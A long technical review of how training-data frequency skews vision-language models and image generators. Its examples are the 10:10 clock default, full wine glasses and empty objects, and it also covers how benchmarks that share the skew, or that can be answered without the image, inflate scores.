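Missing combinations would matter much less if a model could learn the parts separately and combine them, and there is some evidence that CLIP can. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on retrieval examples whose objects all occurred in the training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often as it did with familiar combinations, and was only slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture.

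The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. For two objects with a million and 100 training examples, that is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 100} = 10{,}000$, far below the ordinary average of 500,050. A rare object therefore lowers the expected success rate for the whole combination, even when the other object is common.

There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. A combination counted as seen only if the caption named every object, so some of the "new" combinations had probably appeared in training pictures with incomplete captions. The main results also counted a model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses, which a model can sometimes achieve by recognising just one of the objects.

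A stricter test found a clear cost. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie measured how unusual a pair of words is by its pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If 1% of captions mention dogs and 0.1% mention skateboards, 10 captions in a million would mention both by chance. If 100 captions mention both, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 10 and the PMI is positive. If only one caption does, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. PMI therefore distinguishes pairs that occur less often than chance predicts from pairs that are rare only because the things in them are rare.

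Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with some other object, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Using a much larger CLIP model reduced the gap only from 14.8 points to 13.4. Generated pictures of odd pairs might just be of lower quality, so they also pasted small images of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, and there the gap was 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs shrank it to 1 point on other edited photographs but hardly helped with the generated pictures. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, also answered questions about pictures less accurately when the words in the question and answer seldom occur together.

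So CLIP can often recognise familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, but less reliably. Some properties should carry over to new combinations better than others. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas the moments before a game look nothing like those before an exam. Clock times may carry over more like colours, because the hands at 4:35 form the same angle on any dial seen from the front.

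Uselis and colleagues studied when recombination works by training networks from scratch on small, controlled datasets of simple pictures with two properties, such as colour and shape. When each value appeared in only one combination, so that, say, every red thing was square, the network had no way of learning whether "red" referred to the colour or the shape. Its accuracy on new combinations was 60–80% lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many pictures. When it saw more than three-quarters of the combinations, it scored above 90% on the remaining ones in most of the datasets. Rarity and absence therefore differ in practice, because accuracy improved with new combinations but barely with more pictures of the same ones.

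In the networks that recombined well, the vector for a picture was close to the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape, so 40 vectors could describe all 400 combinations of 20 colours and 20 shapes. Uselis and colleagues (2026) proved that, under standard training and some idealised conditions, a model that recombines perfectly must have this additive structure. They also found that in CLIP and several newer image encoders, such sums explained about 40–60% of the variation in the models' vectors, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Encoders with more of this structure did better on combinations they had not seen.

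### Tests on newer models

A model can score high on rare combinations without being better at recombining familiar words. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, studied a model that matches descriptions such as "cut onion" with first-person kitchen videos. It did better on verb-noun pairs from its training data than on new pairs of familiar words. Among the pairs it had seen, it did better on the more frequent ones, even after accounting for how common the verb and the noun were separately.

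They also gave the model a choice between the right description and one with a single word changed. For frequent pairs, it preferred the right noun ("cut onion" over "cut tomato") by a wider margin than for rarer pairs, but the right verb ("cut onion" over "wash onion") by a slightly narrower one. Then, without retraining the model, they adjusted its scores according to how often each pair had occurred in training. Retrieval improved, but the model's ability to match the right verb with the right noun hardly changed. The benchmark makes it easier to improve retrieval without improving this ability, because it scores verbs and nouns separately and gives "wash onion" half credit for a video of someone cutting an onion.

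Image generators have trouble with rare combinations too. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term *compositional rarity* for requests whose parts are common but whose combination has a probability near zero in the training data, such as a dolphin with thorns. Realistic combinations can also cause trouble. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) gives the examples of a snowy beach and a rainbow at night, requests that often produce something more ordinary.

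The evidence on how frequency affects recent vision-language models is mostly indirect. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still have difficulty with rare objects and attributes this to a shortage of training examples. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, neither of which is current, were better at recognising emotions whose names are more common in books. Word counts from English and Chinese books gave similar results. But word counts in books are a poor substitute for counts of training images, and common emotions such as happiness may also be easier to see in a face. A direct test needs the training data, which the companies behind the strongest models do not publish, so the evidence for the log-linear relation comes mainly from older, open models.

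## How a common configuration becomes a default answer

When asked for a rare clock time, many image generators keep drawing the time that dominates their training pictures instead of making mistakes all over the dial. Brian Moore, an artist, told Popular Science that he got "a lot of 10:10s" from an image generator even when he asked very specifically for another time.

A *default answer* is the common configuration that a model produces regardless of the input. Image generators draw it, and vision-language models give it in words, for instance when they read 10:10 on a clock that shows another time or report the usual number of legs for an animal whose leg count has been altered.

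### Weighing evidence against expectation

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the ideal way to combine earlier expectations with new evidence. Its odds form compares two possibilities at a time. For a piece of evidence $E$, such as a blurred picture of a clock,

$$\frac{P(10{:}10 \mid E)}{P(2{:}35 \mid E)} = \frac{P(10{:}10)}{P(2{:}35)} \times \frac{P(E \mid 10{:}10)}{P(E \mid 2{:}35)}.$$

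The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, which is how many times more probable 10:10 is than 2:35, given the evidence. The first fraction on the right, the *prior odds*, compares how common the two times were to begin with. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how often evidence like $E$ occurs with each time.

Suppose that half of the clocks in a training set show 10:10 and the other 719 settings share the rest evenly. Each of those settings then accounts for about 0.07% of the clocks, and the prior odds of 10:10 against 2:35 are 719 to 1. If a blurred picture is 100 times as likely to come from a clock showing 2:35 as from one showing 10:10, the posterior odds still favour 10:10 by about 7 to 1 (719 ÷ 100).

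Stronger evidence reverses the result. The odds from independent clues multiply, so a second clue as good as the first would raise the evidence for 2:35 to 10,000 to 1. After accounting for the skew, 2:35 would then be more likely than the default by about 14 to 1. A sharp photograph might favour 2:35 by a million to one, and then the skew would hardly matter. In this example, the default is the more likely answer only when the evidence for 2:35 is weaker than 719 to 1.

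Training pushes a neural network towards the same result, although the network doesn't apply this formula explicitly. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If seven out of eight training pictures with a certain kind of blur show 10:10, the network minimizes its loss on those pictures by giving 10:10 a probability of seven-eighths.

How a model chooses an answer from its probabilities can then exaggerate the skew. A model that always gives its most probable answer would answer 10:10 for all of those pictures. If it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it would give another answer about once in eight. An ideal image generator also picks at random this way, so if the request didn't specify a time, it would draw 10:10 about as often as its training pictures show it.

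### When the best guess is still a mistake

In the example, 10:10 is the best answer if the pictures a model is given resemble its training pictures. About 88% of the blurred clocks that show either 10:10 or 2:35 show 10:10, so a model that answered 2:35 would be wrong far more often. Answering 10:10 is *optimal under the training distribution*, meaning that no other policy would get more answers right on pictures drawn from that distribution.

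The answer 10:10 is still wrong for a clock that shows 2:35, but any method of guessing is wrong sometimes. The problem is more serious when the model is used where clocks don't mostly show 10:10. A working station clock is as likely to show 2:35 as 10:10 at a random moment, so the prior odds there are 1 to 1. With the same evidence, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favor of 2:35, and a model that still uses the prior odds from shop photographs will choose wrongly nearly every time.

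Even when a picture isn't blurred, the evidence may be weak because the model reads it badly. A sharp picture of a clock gives strong evidence of the time to anyone who can tell where the hands point. If a model gets evidence that favors the correct time by only 100 to 1 from such a picture, falling back on 10:10 is a sensible response to its own poor reading, and training data with a more even spread of times would help less than one might hope.

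Suppose that the picture favours 2:35 by 100 to 1 over every other time. With the skewed training set, 10:10 has a probability of about 47% and 2:35 about 6.5%. With an even training set, 2:35 becomes the best guess, but its probability is still only 12% (100 out of 819) because there are 719 other possible times. Most answers would still be wrong, but they would be spread across many times instead of all being 10:10. So the model makes so many mistakes mainly because it reads the picture poorly, and the skew largely determines which wrong answer it gives.

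The rarity of clocks showing 2:35 shouldn't matter when a model draws one, as it can when a model reads one, because the request is an instruction. But training teaches a generator only which pictures tend to go with which captions, so in effect it treats the request as evidence about the picture. That evidence could be very weak, because few captions include a time, and those that do may refer to something else, such as when the photograph was taken. If "2:35" appears in captions for dials at 10:10 almost as often as in captions for dials at 2:35, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and what the model draws depends mostly on the prior, meaning how common each setting is in the training pictures. This is an inference from how people write captions, and confirming it would require a count of clock captions.

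### Three clocks and fifty-two image generators

Cazzaniga measured how strong the default is and what it takes to move it. He used 52 image generators available on a commercial platform called Magnific. Every request described three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks depending on the scene. The targets were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, all far from 10:10, and their order changed between rounds so that no time stayed in one position. The description of the clocks was the same throughout, and only the instruction about the time varied:

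- **No time.** The request left the hands free.
- **Digits.** The request listed the three times as numbers.
- **Words.** The request described where each hand should point. For 2:35, the hour hand was to be seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3 and the minute hand exactly at the 7.
- **Words and a drawing.** The same description came with a plain diagram of three dials showing the right times, which a script had drawn without any AI model.

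All 52 models received the request without a time. The 20 that Cazzaniga classed as current also received the other versions, except for two that could not accept a diagram.

Two AI readers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then examined every picture. The pictures had random codes for names, and the readers were not told the model, the request or the target times. A Google model read the dials on which they disagreed, and Cazzaniga settled the last 20 of 5,385. The readers might share a mistake, and nobody has yet checked a random sample of their agreed readings by eye. In particular, an AI reader could itself lean towards 10:10. The procedure reduces that risk by working out the result from the reported position of each hand, never from the reported time.

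When the request named no time, the share of pictures with all three clocks at 10:10 (67% overall) was 62% for the 32 older models and 69% for the 20 current ones. The default has therefore not faded in newer models, although each older model contributed only three pictures. The current models gave these results:

| Request | Pictures | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
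| No time | 180 | no target | 69% |
| Digits | 180 | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 180 | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 162 | 75% | 2% |

Writing the time in digits greatly weakened the default, but two-thirds of the pictures still had at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands in words did no better than digits, with a paired difference of −4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10 to +1). Adding the drawing improved results by 37 points over digits on the models that could use it (95% confidence interval 28 to 45).

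Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 current models that both platforms offered. On Higgsfield, 54% of pictures were fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing, compared with 52%, 45% and 80% for the same models on Magnific. The close match suggests that the results don't depend much on the platform or on one lucky run, but the repeat test didn't cover other models.

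The drawing's success means that most of these models can place clock hands at unusual angles. They could copy those angles from the drawing, though, so this result doesn't show whether they can work them out from a time. Some also copied the drawing's plain look and produced flatter dials, which may be easier to draw or easier for the AI readers to read.

The 10:10 default also accounts for only part of the errors. With digits, 309 of the 540 dials from current models were wrong or unreadable, and 136 of those (44%) were at 10:10. On another 26, the model had swapped the hour and minute hands. Most of the rest showed some other wrong time, so a model that stopped defaulting to 10:10 would still make many errors.

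### Differences between the models

The average of 34% describes hardly any of the 20 models. Given the times in digits, eight of them produced 59 of the 61 fully correct pictures, and eleven produced none at all. These six show the range on Magnific:

| Model | Dials at 10:10 when no time requested | Correct pictures with digits | Correct pictures with the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
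| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GPT 2.5 Flare and a sister model, GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time under every kind of request, on both platforms. At the other extreme, MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro set every dial to 10:10, whether the request gave the time in digits, described the hands or gave no time at all.

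Seedream 5 Pro and Ideogram 4.5 are the most informative pair. Seedream had a strong default, drawing 10:10 on 24 of 27 dials when free to choose the time, but it never defaulted to 10:10 when the request gave times in digits. Ideogram seldom drew 10:10, yet it got no picture right from digits. Nine pictures per model is a small sample, but the 18 from Higgsfield showed the same pattern. A strong default is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. In Bayesian terms, the request gave Seedream strong enough evidence to overcome its prior, whereas Ideogram had no strong prior for 10:10 and apparently got too little from the request to place the hands.

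In a pilot run with an earlier version of the request, the model wrote the requested time on the dial as text in six pictures, either in a date window or in place of a numeral, and left the hands at 10:10. One picture from Seedream 4 showed three watches with 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 printed in their date windows and the hands of all three at 10:10. The model had reproduced the requested digits but had not converted them into hand positions. Cazzaniga suggests that these models are weak at turning a described arrangement into drawn geometry and have a strong bias toward one pose. He leaves other explanations open, including that models give little weight to long lines of instructions.

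His experiment also doesn't test where the preference comes from. Testing this directly would require training the same model twice from scratch, once on clocks mostly set to 10:10 and once on clocks with evenly spread times, and comparing what the two versions draw.

### Supplying the angles as numbers

Güzelant and colleagues came closer to such a test, because they controlled the clock pictures used for further training. They began with four older open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. When asked for clocks showing each quarter-hour, each model put both hands within 6 degrees of the right position in fewer than 1% of its pictures.

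Three automatic clock readers put the hands' average error between 88 and 92 degrees. A model that ignored the requested time would average exactly 90 degrees, because every target position has another directly opposite it, and a hand's distances to the two always add up to 180 degrees. The requested time therefore had almost no influence on where these models put the hands.

This is even more striking because image generators normally amplify the effect of the request through *guidance*, a technique that compares predictions made with and without the request. In an idealised account, a guidance setting of $w$ raises the likelihood ratio to the power $w$. Güzelant and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a setting of 7.5. At that setting, in the imaginary training set with prior odds of 719 to 1, a request that favoured 2:35 by only about 2.4 to 1 would cancel the prior, since $2.4^{7.5}$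 is roughly 710. Real models depart from this ideal, but the calculation suggests that the request gave the model almost no usable information about the hands.

Generators did still favour 10:10 when the requested times varied, some of them much more than others:

| Generator | Pictures | Share of readable clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
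| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |

But at least half of the readable clocks from every generator showed a time other than 10:10. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 produced almost no correct clocks in the main test, so most of their failures must have been something other than an exact 10:10, though some were probably close to it.

Güzelant and colleagues then replaced the written time with the angles of the hands. Measured clockwise from twelve, the angles for hour $h$ and minute $m$ are

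$$\theta_{\text{hour}} = 360^\circ \times \frac{h + m/60}{12}, \qquad \theta_{\text{minute}} = 360^\circ \times \frac{m}{60},$$

with twelve o'clock counted as $h = 0$. At 2:35 the hour hand is at 77.5 degrees and the minute hand at 210. The program passes on the sine and cosine of each angle, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are almost the same direction, also have almost the same numbers. A small network turns these numbers into two vectors, one for each hand, and they take the place of words in the request.

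The team trained this network, together with a small add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 pictures of clocks with known hand positions. For part of the training, they tied each vector to the area of the picture containing the matching hand. A later stage taught the model to prefer the right assignment of the two angles over the swapped one.

The share of clocks with both hands within 6 degrees rose from under 1% to 63%, 72% or 78%, depending on the automatic reader used. Human readers put it at 75% in a sample of 100 pictures. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the average was 72%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The automatic readers' results differed more for times that aren't multiples of five minutes. The share correct was again 78% according to a specialised clock reader, but 51% and 47% according to two vision-language models. It is hard to say which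 was right, because the human readers saw only quarter-hours.

In a control experiment, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clock pictures that were not skewed toward 10:10, with the time given as ordinary text. The pictures covered 712 of the 720 possible times, and about 6 showed 10:10, compared with an average of 14.5 per time. Accuracy stayed below 1%. Describing the hand positions in the request, with no further training, didn't help either.

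At least for this model, training on clocks without a surplus of 10:10 was not enough. But the fine-tuning changed only the small add-on and left the text encoder fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if it had seen evenly spread times from the beginning. Exact angles alone were not enough either. Accuracy was at most 1% when the team supplied them as plain numbers, without the sines and cosines, and about 10% when it left out the step that ties each vector to an area of the picture. The main obstacle seems to have been connecting the request with the right parts of the drawing.

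The results were similar for round food. The team asked for portions of pizzas, pies and other circular things, such as 40% of a cookie. The four models often drew the whole object or a conventional slice, and only about 20% of their pictures were within a tenth of the requested portion. A model that drew half a pizza every time would have scored about 21%. Accuracy rose to 89.5% when the team supplied the angles as numbers, and was almost as high for kinds of objects that were not in the training pictures.

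### The full wine glass

The best-known default apart from 10:10 is the partly filled wine glass. On 24 October 2024 a Reddit user challenged others to make ChatGPT draw a completely full glass of wine. *Ivre, l'IA générative ne sait pas bien générer des verres de vin*, an article on the French technology site Numerama, reports that a few participants came close. Numerama's own attempts with the generators DALL-E and Midjourney always produced half-full glasses, often beautifully lit, however it phrased the request.

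Pictures of wine glasses probably show them partly filled because people usually serve wine that way, filling the glass to about a third or sometimes half. Numerama found mostly partly filled glasses on Google even when it searched for ones filled to the brim. If serving habits are the cause, the skew in wine pictures, unlike the one in watch pictures, would exist even without advertising photos.

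This default is weaker in newer models. OpenAI released GPT-4o's built-in image generator on 25 March 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025), and Windows Central reported that a Reddit user had used it to generate a glass filled to the brim. In Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, GPT-4o's glasses were almost full and sometimes completely full, while Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed.

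Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback for AI training, also tried to teach Stable Diffusion to draw a full glass of wine. Photographs of full glasses were too scarce to train on, so the company used the model's own pictures. The model drew 12,800 pairs of glasses in each of two training runs. People chose the better picture in one run and GPT-4o chose it in the other, and training made pictures like the winners more likely. The glasses gradually became fuller. This could work only because some of the original glasses held more wine than others, so the judges could choose the fuller ones. The model must therefore have been able to draw fuller glasses before training, but was unlikely to.

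When Rapidata tried a related training method, the glasses did fill up, but the liquid looked more like beer. Beer is often served to the brim, so the model may have produced full glasses by shifting toward a more familiar image, a full glass of beer.

OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models, still uses the wine glass as a test. Its *Media benchmarks* includes a request for white wine level with the rim because, it says, almost every wine photograph in training data shows a glass about a third full, though it gives no count. Cazzaniga, writing in October 2026, also cites the full glass as a well-known case where written instructions sometimes fail to override the default. Some models have clearly been able to draw a full glass since 2025, but the published evidence is mostly individual examples, so it is unclear how many current models succeed or how reliably.

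### Empty shelves and other unusual requests

Some requests fail because they ask for something that is usually present to be missing. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, asked five open models for things like an empty tumbler or a kitchen counter without food. An AI judge accepted between 19% and 38% of the pictures, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues point out that most web pictures of kitchen shelves show full ones, and that captions seldom mention what is missing. CLIP's text encoder, which many generators use, also handles negation badly, so a request for a counter "without any food" may work partly as a request for food.

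Like Rapidata, Chen and colleagues used a model's own output to improve it. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw empty objects, kept the pictures that passed an automatic check, and fine-tuned the models on 7,600 of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5's score rose from 38% to 54%, which means it could already draw empty objects, but not reliably. The size of the gain is less certain, because the AI model that graded the results had also selected the training pictures. The scores it gave rose by about 25 points on average across all five models, compared with 17 on a separate automatic measure.

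Researchers who need unusual pictures for their experiments encounter the same preference for the familiar. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how hard it was to generate clear pictures of subjects such as animals with an altered number of legs. The rejected pictures are consistent with generators favouring familiar arrangements, but some were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

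*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) calls the pattern "prior lock-in". Scores dropped substantially when requests moved from ordinary scenes to explicitly described unusual ones, and dropped further when the model had to work out the unusual result for itself. Models that did best on ordinary scenes, such as Qwen-Image, did not always have a matching advantage on unusual ones. The paper suggests that stronger expectations interfere with drawing unusual scenes. That may be true of some models, but a model could also improve only on ordinary scenes, without that improvement hindering it on unusual ones. Seedream 5 Pro has one of the stronger preferences for 10:10, yet it correctly drew all the clock times that Cazzaniga requested in digits.

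## How a test with the same skew inflates a score

Anyone who asks an image generator for a clock showing 2:35 and gets one showing 10:10 can see the mistake. A vision-language model's tendency to answer 10:10 is harder to notice, because on a test where most clocks show 10:10, that answer is usually correct. This is an example of *shared skew*, in which a test over-represents the same configurations as the training data.

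An accuracy score is a weighted average. If a share $q_c$ of the test pictures shows configuration $c$, and the model answers a fraction $a_c$ of those correctly, its score is

$$S = \sum_c q_c\,a_c.$$

Suppose that 80% of the watches in a test show 10:10. A program that ignores the picture and always answers 10:10 scores 80%. On a *balanced test*, in which the builders sample all 720 combinations of hour and minute evenly, the same program scores about 0.14%.

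Now take a model that correctly reads 30% of clocks, whatever time they show, and answers 10:10 for the rest. On the skewed test it scores $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.86$, or 86%. On the balanced test it scores 30%, plus a tenth of a point for when 10:10 happens to be right. The difference of about 56 points is *apparent competence*, the part of a high score that disappears when the test no longer favours the common configurations.

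A skewed test can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model reads 70% of clocks correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the dial. It scores about 70% on either test, so it ranks below the first model on the skewed test and well above it on the balanced one.

### Working back from the score to the skill

If a model reads a fraction $r$ of all clocks and answers 10:10 for the rest, its score on a test with a share $q$ of 10:10 pictures is $r + (1-r)q$. Solving for $r$ gives

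$$r = \frac{S-q}{1-q} = \frac{0.86-0.80}{1-0.80} = 0.30.$$

The formula assumes that the model reads 10:10 no better than other times and that it answers 10:10 whenever it fails to read a clock. If it answered 10:10 in only half of its failures and gave scattered answers in the rest, a score of 86% would mean that it reads about 77% of clocks. If it never answered 10:10 when it failed, it would read 86%. The result is also sensitive to the share of 10:10 pictures. If that share were actually 82%, the formula would give 22% instead of 30%.

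Without those assumptions, the formula still gives a lower limit. The 10:10 pictures can contribute at most 80 of the 86 points, so at least 6 must come from the other times, which make up 20% of the test. The model therefore gets at least 30% of the other times right. It could also get all of them right, if all its mistakes were on 10:10 pictures. We can't tell which is the case from the score alone.

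A test, like a training set, can miss a rare configuration by chance. If a configuration has a 0.1% share, a random test of 1,000 pictures has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of containing none. There is another 37% chance that it contains exactly one, in which case the model's measured accuracy on that configuration is either 0% or 100%. To expect 30 examples, the builders would need 30,000 pictures. (A balanced test of 1,000 clocks has only one or two of each time as well. That is enough to estimate average accuracy but not accuracy on 4:35.)

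### Answering questions about pictures without looking

The best-documented case of shared skew comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. The widely used VQA dataset contained about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was 87% accurate.

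The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. The skew towards "yes" therefore came from how people made the test, and it would have existed even if the photographs had been a fair sample of the world.

A dataset can have as many "no" answers as "yes" answers overall while 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes", so Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset question by question. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to choose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong.

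This worked only partly. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable picture, sometimes because the alternative is rare, like a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was much more balanced than the original, but some answers were still more common than others.

| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
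|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Similar design, with the picture | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA contest | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

All three models lost six or seven points when only the test changed. In the original setting, adding the picture to the question-only design raised the score by only 6 points, so the question alone was enough for most of that model's 54%. Training on balanced data recovered much of the loss, but the balanced training set was about twice as large. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB scored 56.1%.

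In VQA v2, the same answers were still common in both training and testing, so a model could gain by guessing them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage by grouping questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then putting each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" went into training, the test questions with that opening had other answers. The researchers also kept the test material familiar, and 99% of the significant words in its questions appeared in training too.

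In this version, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), every model did far worse than on VQA v2. MCB fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and the question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2 (52.0% to 51.6%) but lower on VQA-CP (25.0% to 27.5%).

These drops probably exaggerate how poorly the models interpreted images. SAN answered only 38% of the yes/no questions correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that leans towards the common training answers scores higher when the test has the same skew. When the test reverses the skew, that leaning lowers the score, even on pictures where the model had some weak evidence for the right answer. Its score on a neutral test would probably fall between the two.

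### Shortcuts in current benchmarks

Today's models have another advantage over those of 2016, because their language components encode a lot of knowledge about the world. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator from general knowledge, or learn that a particular benchmark favours certain answers.

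The usual check is a *blind test*, in which researchers remove the picture and ask the question anyway. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which audits questions about traffic videos, defines two useful quantities for questions with $K$ options:

$$\text{blind gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}} - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{visual gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{video}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}.$$

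The first is how far a model beats guessing without seeing anything, and the second is how much the video adds.

Models often score high on image benchmarks without seeing the pictures. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. The models scored 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The researchers discarded 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them too often from the text alone.

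*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy and often described the missing picture as if they had seen it. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no picture and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most question categories, so the result of a test without images also depends on the wording of the prompt.

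The same team trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a separate set of test questions, it outscored all the leading models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The comparison favours the model because it had learned the benchmark's patterns. But a reader unfamiliar with the experiment would take such a score as evidence that the model can interpret X-rays, when it had never received an image.

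An ordinary blind test measures what a model already gets right, and it can miss patterns that a model would learn from similar data. Brown and colleagues look for those by training on the test itself. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has had its turn. (This is an audit for a benchmark's designers, who know the answers.)

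| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training on the other questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, which covers videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench both generate their questions from templates. Over half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2", which was also the most common answer to "How many" questions in VQA. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, the answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and a bookcase in none of 42. MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, probably by using general knowledge.

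These patterns affect even models that weren't trained on the test's own questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Having the video therefore added only 1.6 points more than it did before fine-tuning, so the higher score is weak evidence that the model understands space better.

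They then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell to 32.0 and its score with video to 48.7, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. The smaller test isn't a direct replacement for the original, because the rules removed far more of some types of question than others.

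### Reading blind scores carefully

Some questions seem not to need a picture only by chance. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark designed to include only questions that require the picture. For 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without it. When the researchers shuffled the results without the picture among the questions, so that any match was a coincidence, the figure was still 17.0%, which is 3.2 percentage points lower. On more than half of the questions where the picture made no difference, all three models were wrong both with and without it, which is not evidence of a shortcut.

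The same problem affects the "70–80%" figure in *Mirage*. A model that scores 60% with pictures and guesses among five options without them keeps a third of its accuracy by chance. Asadi and colleagues also cleaned three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the pictures. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. With five options per question, three models guessing independently would lead to 49% being removed ($1 - 0.8^3$).

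Cleaned tests can even understate a model's ability. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions are ones it had answered incorrectly without seeing the image, so if the wording leads it to the same answer again, it will be wrong again. The paper therefore recommends using these scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

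It is less clear how much shortcuts distort rankings. The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks in *Mirage*, but that test covered only three models. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models before and after removing questions that were answerable from text, too easy or faulty, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. When models differ widely in ability, a shared shortcut may raise all their scores without changing their order.

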